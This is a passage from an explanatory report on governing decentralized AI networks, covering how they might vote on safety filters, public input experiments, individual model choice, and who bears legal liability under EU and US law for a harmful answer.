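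The rule for a deadlock matters as much as the votes. If both chambers have to approve every change, disagreement keeps existing filters in place but also blocks new ones, even after someone discovers a new danger. A more cautious rule would let either chamber impose a temporary filter and require both to agree before removing it. Operators or users could abuse this power to block things they merely dislike, so each temporary filter would need an expiry date.

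The network also has to decide who counts as a user. If each account gets one vote, people can gain extra votes by opening fake accounts. Allocating votes in proportion to spending would let operators gain user votes by buying from themselves. If the network keeps 5 per cent of each payment, an operator who buys $10,000 of answers from its own machines gets $9,500 back, so $10,000 worth of user votes costs $500 plus electricity. Verifying that each voter is a different person would prevent this, but users would give up some privacy.

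#### A representative public panel

A panel can include people who neither run machines nor use the model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It built on Anthropic's method of training a model with a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI system uses to judge the model's answers during training.

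About 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in characteristics such as age, income and region, took part through Polis, an online discussion tool. They voted on one another's statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own, producing about 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. Polis grouped people with similar voting patterns, and the researchers favoured statements that had support across the groups and turned them into principles. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

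Anthropic trained one small model on each list, and the two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Allen and colleagues report that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the one trained on the standard principles. The results are encouraging evidence that ordinary people can contribute principles without making a model worse. They don't establish that a panel can settle a bitter dispute, because selecting statements with broad support filters out much of what people disagree about. The participants also all came from one country.

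Researchers at Google DeepMind had language models draft statements that people with different opinions could accept. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded several projects, including Inclusive.AI, which tested how different ways of distributing voting tokens affected the results and people's sense of fairness. Allen and colleagues report that opinions changed often, participants weren't always representative, and polarising questions were hard to settle. They conclude that companies have explored public input without meaningfully adopting it. In 2025, OpenAI did revise parts of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, after surveying about 1,000 people in different countries, though the company decided which suggestions to accept.

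A panel on the filter should consider what risk is acceptable before it considers the software. It might decide that the model must not help people enter a system without the owner's permission, and that a filter may wrongly block at most one harmless question in 200. Engineers would then find that the present filter wrongly blocks twice as many as that. The answer would be to improve or replace the filter, but a simple vote on whether to remove it might never lead to either.

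The size of the panel matters when opinion is divided. If 55 per cent of the public would keep the filter, a random panel of 100 people has about a 13 per cent chance of having a majority against it. For a panel of 1,000, the chance is below 0.1 per cent. But a large panel has less time to question experts, so a network might use a survey of 1,000 people to check the conclusions of a smaller group that has studied the evidence.

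None of this binds operators by itself. In its experiment, Anthropic trained the model and could have ignored the public. A network's rules could limit payment to operators running software the panel has approved, and the network could check compliance by sending nodes hidden test requests that the filter should block. An operator could still run its own unfiltered copy outside the network.

#### Individual choice among models

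The last alternative needs no collective vote, because each user picks a model and its settings, and operators run whatever people want and will pay for. AI Horde already lets its volunteers choose many of their filters. Allen and colleagues raise the related possibility of different communities governing different versions of a model on shared infrastructure, since people can adapt openly available models at reasonable cost.

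Choosing a model also means choosing values. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* compares the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's emphasises good character, while OpenAI's contains more explicit directions and a detailed hierarchy of instructions. If enough operators offer both, users can choose the approach they prefer without imposing it on anyone else, and they don't have to agree on questions such as whether an assistant should be formal or funny.

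Individual choice works badly for the hacking filter. Careful users would keep it, programmers tired of refusals might switch it off, and attackers certainly would. The filter would then protect hardly anyone, because the attackers it was meant to stop would have removed it. A network could keep the filter for everyone except verified security researchers, but someone would have to decide who qualifies and check that operators respect the decision.

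## Who is legally responsible

Someone harmed by an AI system on a network with many owners may find it harder to know whom to sue than someone harmed by a company's chatbot, because several parties help produce each answer. Legislators also wrote most of the laws that might apply with a single company in mind.

Suppose a woman in Lyon takes warfarin, a medicine that thins the blood, and asks a chat service whether she can also take ibuprofen. The model wrongly tells her that the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Five parties contributed to that answer:

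- A developer trained the model and published its weights.
- A company ran the gateway, in this case a website.
- An operator's machine generated the answer.
- Voters approved the model and rejected a filter for medical questions.
- Programmers wrote the protocol, the software that connects everyone else.

A person suing the operator would need evidence of which machine and model produced the answer. They can get it only if the network kept records such as signed receipts or activation fingerprints.

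### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the provider charges nothing. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A patient who uses an AI service for personal reasons is therefore not a deployer, but a pharmacist who uses the same service at work is.

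The Act distinguishes between models and systems. The published weights are a model, and a chatbot built on them is a system. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the gateway company is probably the provider of the chatbot, because it offers the chatbot under its own name. Among other things, the company has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

A gateway's role is less clear if it only connects programmers to someone else's unaltered model. The Act's definition of a distributor covers suppliers of AI systems but does not mention models.

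The operator is the hardest party to classify. It loads the model onto its own machine, may add instructions or filters, and earns money from the answers, which all suggest that it is a deployer. But it doesn't decide what the service is for, and a cloud company that rents out a server does not normally count as the deployer of its customer's chatbot. An operator in a replica network that writes its own standing instructions looks most like a deployer, while one that runs layers 33 to 48 in a split network looks more like a supplier of computing power. Neither the Commission nor a court seems to have decided the question. The classification has little practical effect for now, because most of a deployer's duties under the Act apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and an ordinary chatbot is not one of them.

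Voters are probably neither providers nor deployers when they choose among finished models, as on Gonka, but their position is less certain if the network trains its own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator as the provider when a consortium has a model developed, although the consortium itself may be the provider. On this reading, Covenant AI would be the provider of Covenant-72B because it directed the training, and the operators would not be. The guidelines don't settle who the provider is when a network has no coordinator.

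The protocol's developers don't become providers just by writing software that carries messages between machines. They may become providers if they also run the official chat site.

### Open weights and modified models

Providers of general-purpose models have to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B exceeds that threshold, but INTELLECT-1, at about 6 × 10^22 operations, does not.

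The first two duties do not apply if the developer publishes the weights and the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold.

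An operator that retrains a model can become a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations. The new provider's duties then cover only its changes.

The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changes. Covenant's chat training did much to shape the model's answers but used only about 1.3 per cent as many tokens as the main run. An unrelated operator could have done that training without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. Adding a hidden instruction requires no training. An operator that offers the altered model to the public under its own name might still be the provider of a new AI system.

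### Who would compensate the patient

The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the fine goes to the patient, because the AI Act does not regulate compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so the patient must rely on national law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive for compensation.

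The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect a university that publishes weights. The exemption would not protect a company that uses those weights to build a commercial chatbot, so the gateway company is the most likely to have to pay.

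The patient would still have to show that the wrong answer was a defect in the product. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product under the old directive. A gateway company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The patient could reply that a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so software that produces dangerous ones is itself faulty. Her argument seems stronger, but the court has not yet had to decide the question.

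### Conduit, cache or host

The gateway and the operator may argue that they only passed on information. The EU's Digital Services Act protects three kinds of intermediary from liability for information that users provide. This protection matters only if another law would make the intermediary liable, because the Act itself does not create liability.

| Category | What the service does | Main conditions for protection |
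|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | carries a user's information or provides access to a network | it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
| Caching | stores information briefly to speed up its delivery to other users | it does not change the information, and removes it promptly after learning that the source has done so |
| Hosting | stores information at a user's request | it does not know of illegal content, and removes it promptly once it does |

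A gateway that forwards a question unchanged resembles a conduit. It looks less like one if it chooses the model, adds instructions or filters the answer, because it then selects or changes what it carries.

The operator has a weaker case because the patient provided only the question, and the model generated the false answer on the operator's machine. An operator in a split network still helps produce the answer, even if it argues that its layers only transform numbers on their way to the next machine. The attention cache doesn't make the operator a caching service either, because the cache is used to calculate the next token, not to deliver the same information to other users.

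The hosting category fits a website where developers upload weights for others to download. It fits an operator poorly because the operator stores the weights for its own business, not at the patient's request. It would fit a gateway better if the patient published her conversation on a page there, although the gateway's service would have helped write the content.

The Court of Justice seems not to have ruled on whether AI output can count as information provided by a user. The three categories predate chatbots, and a service can belong to one of them for one function and to none for another. Even a protected conduit or host may have to obey a court order to stop an infringement.

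### Liability for voting in the United States

American courts have begun to consider whether people who govern a network by voting are responsible for what it does. The cases concern finance, but the same question would arise if a patient in California sued the voters of an AI network.

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO over an unregistered trading service. The agency described the DAO as an association of the token holders who had voted on how to run the service. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in 2023 the court entered a default judgment against it, with a penalty of about $644,000. The court did not order any individual voter to pay. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* explains that the court found the CFTC had pleaded enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California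 law. Because the court heard no opposing argument, its decision is weak guidance for contested cases. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a case about Ooki's predecessor, a court noted that token holders could be members of a general partnership.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further into who the partners might be. Andrew Samuels lost money on tokens of Lido, an Ethereum staking service, and claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities. Midpage's case summary, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), records the defence that Lido was merely autonomous software and could not be sued. In November 2024 a federal court in California rejected this defence and found that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

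The court let the claims against the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly continue because the complaint described their part in governing or managing Lido. It dismissed a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that it had taken part in governance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2025).

JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* cites a California rule that makes partners jointly and severally liable unless they agree otherwise. If a court awarded a victim $1 million, the victim could collect it all from one partner, who would then have to recover money from the others. An operator with 0.5 per cent of the votes might therefore have to pay the full award.

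The Defiant's headline, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, overstates the ruling. The judge left the exact limits of the partnership to be decided later, on the evidence. The latest decision on record seems to be from September 2025, when the court found that the right to private arbitration had been waived because it was claimed too late, according to Duane Morris (2025). No final judgment appears to have followed by late 2026, so the case still doesn't establish that anyone is liable for voting.

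Lido's community disputed the partnership theory. Its forum proposal *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO* asked token holders to pay a company, Dolphin CL, to argue that Lido was not a legal entity. The proposal noted that no agreement provided for anyone to represent Lido in court. That supports the argument that Lido's members never intended to form a partnership, but under California law people can form one without intending to if they carry on a business for profit as co-owners.

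Gonka's operators fit parts of that description, since they vote on spending from a common fund and share the newly issued coins. But each owns its machines and competes with the others for income, so a court could treat them as one joint business or as many small ones.

The dismissal of Robot Ventures also gives voters a reason to abstain. If taking part in governance creates a risk of liability and abstaining avoids it, cautious operators will not vote, and a network that already misses its quorum will miss it more often. A network could reduce this risk by forming a company or another legal entity, which would give its members some protection and give victims an identifiable defendant to sue.

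### Liability for running a machine

An operator can be responsible for what its own machine does, whether or not it votes. In the closest recent American case, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran an Ethereum validator and used it in 2023 to take about $25 million from automated trading programs. Their first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. Protos' *Code is Law* reports that a judge acquitted them of wire fraud and money laundering in 2026 because prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

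The ruling covers only the charges brought and does not make an operator immune. An AI operator that secretly loads a cheaper model could be in a worse legal position than the brothers. If it signs a receipt naming the approved model, it makes a specific false statement to get paid. If the network has terms of use, it has probably broken those too.

An honest operator in the warfarin case would face a different claim, that it carelessly ran the model without a medical filter. State law determines whether a stranger who supplies computing power owes the patient a duty of care. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. It is unsettled whether this protection covers text that a service's own model generates, and an operator would have the same difficulty as under the EU's rules for conduits.

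Congress has considered special protection for people who run nodes. The CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, passed the House of Representatives 294 to 134 in July 2025. The House version would have exempted activities such as operating a node or providing computational work for a blockchain from much of securities and commodities law, but not from the rules against fraud. MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill stalled on 15 September 2026, when it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed in a Senate procedural vote.

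Node operators therefore had no such protection in early December 2026. Two House Democrats said that month that they saw a way to pass a new version in 2027 (MeriTalk, *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027*, 2026). Even the House version would have helped little in the warfarin case, because it covered financial regulation, not injuries from a wrong answer.

### Liability for writing the software

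The prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, tests how far an author is responsible for what strangers do with a program. Prosecutors accused him of helping criminals launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

The case was still open in late 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027, with a possible sentence of up to 40 years. She had not yet ruled on Storm's September 2025 request for an acquittal. Whatever happens at the retrial, he still faces sentencing on the first count unless the judge overturns it. The DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers like Storm, gives the maximum for that count as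 five years.

Storm's lawyers rely partly on a 2026 Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for music piracy merely because it provided a service that some customers misused. A protocol's developers could make the same argument about an AI network. The argument would be weaker if they also ran the gateway, earned money from each request, or knew about a particular abuse and helped it continue.

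The jury convicted Storm of an offence that applies to businesses that transmit money. It has no close equivalent in AI, because transmitting a chatbot's answers does not require a federal licence. The unresolved charges matter more to AI developers because they raise the question of what a software developer must know or intend to be criminally responsible for other people's crimes.

In *Van Loon v. Treasury*, six users challenged the government's sanctions on the Tornado Cash program itself, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the court reasoned that immutable smart contracts, which nobody can change, are not "property" that OFAC may sanction. OFAC then lifted the sanctions. The court did not decide whether an author, operator or user is liable for anything,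 so the prosecution of Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, could continue.

The ruling would probably not help today's AI networks much. Gonka's operators can vote to replace its software, and two of Bittensor's key holders can change the rules on its ledger, which means that much of what runs these networks is not immutable. Operators' GPUs and gateway companies' bank accounts are property in the ordinary sense.

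### Rules for cloud companies and large training runs

Governments have also tried to regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain powerful models. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A 2021 order still provides a basis for the identity checks, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule.

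Identity checks suit a company that signs contracts with its customers and bills them. In an open network, an operator may know nothing about a user except an account on the ledger. Whoever runs the gateway knows more, and would be the natural party to do the checks if a future rule covered gateways.

Rules based on training computation have a similar difficulty. According to Ansari, governments like to regulate computing power because they can detect large training runs, deny people the chips, and count operations. Executive Order 14110 also applied this approach to hardware, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Such rules fit a single large data centre, where one owner knows what the machines are doing and can report it.

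In a network with many owners, each operator knows about its own machines, and perhaps nobody has a duty to add up the total. Ansari points out that the EU, the UK and the US have relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical check. Kryś and colleagues conclude that cloud companies would have to share information with each other before anyone could see some training runs as a whole. If a coordinator such as Covenant AI directs the run, a government can make the coordinator responsible for adding up the total.

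Training thresholds also miss much of what these networks do. Gonka's operators, for example, can serve millions of answers without training a model. The developer's duties depend on the total computation used in training, which doesn't indicate how many people use the model, which filters it has or who switched them off. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. According to Ansari, the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

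In an emergency, a government also needs a person or organization to send its orders to. Anthropic was an obvious recipient for the June 2026 order, but a distributed network may not have a recipient.

### Mueller's objection and the answer from chips

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, thinks it is a mistake to govern AI as a single technology. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he argues that "artificial intelligence" is a varied set of applications that run on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. That system raised the same public concerns long before chatbots. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2025) concludes that no clear line separates governing AI from governing everything else in the system, so proposals to govern AI tend to be unworkable or to require an extraordinary concentration of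 power.

The objection applies strongly to any attempt to supervise computation in general. The same graphics card can run a language model, a video game or a protein simulation. Ansari concedes that power consumption alone does not distinguish AI training from climate modelling or financial calculations. A government that wanted to find every small AI node would have to monitor many ordinary computers, including those of people who have nothing to do with AI.

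Objections about how to define AI have less force against controls on chips, which don't depend on a definition. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, based on the chips' performance, and has also restricted the equipment for making them. Few manufacturers make the most capable chips, so a government can regulate sales without inspecting what anyone computes at home. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to stay useful. They suggest also looking at memory speed and at the equipment that links chips inside a server, which would target large-scale training more precisely.

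Export controls do not reach chips that operators already own, and they do little about small models. Ansari adds that they provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or for what purpose. Chips that count their own operations could help, but he cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. By then, he warns, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to require such chips.
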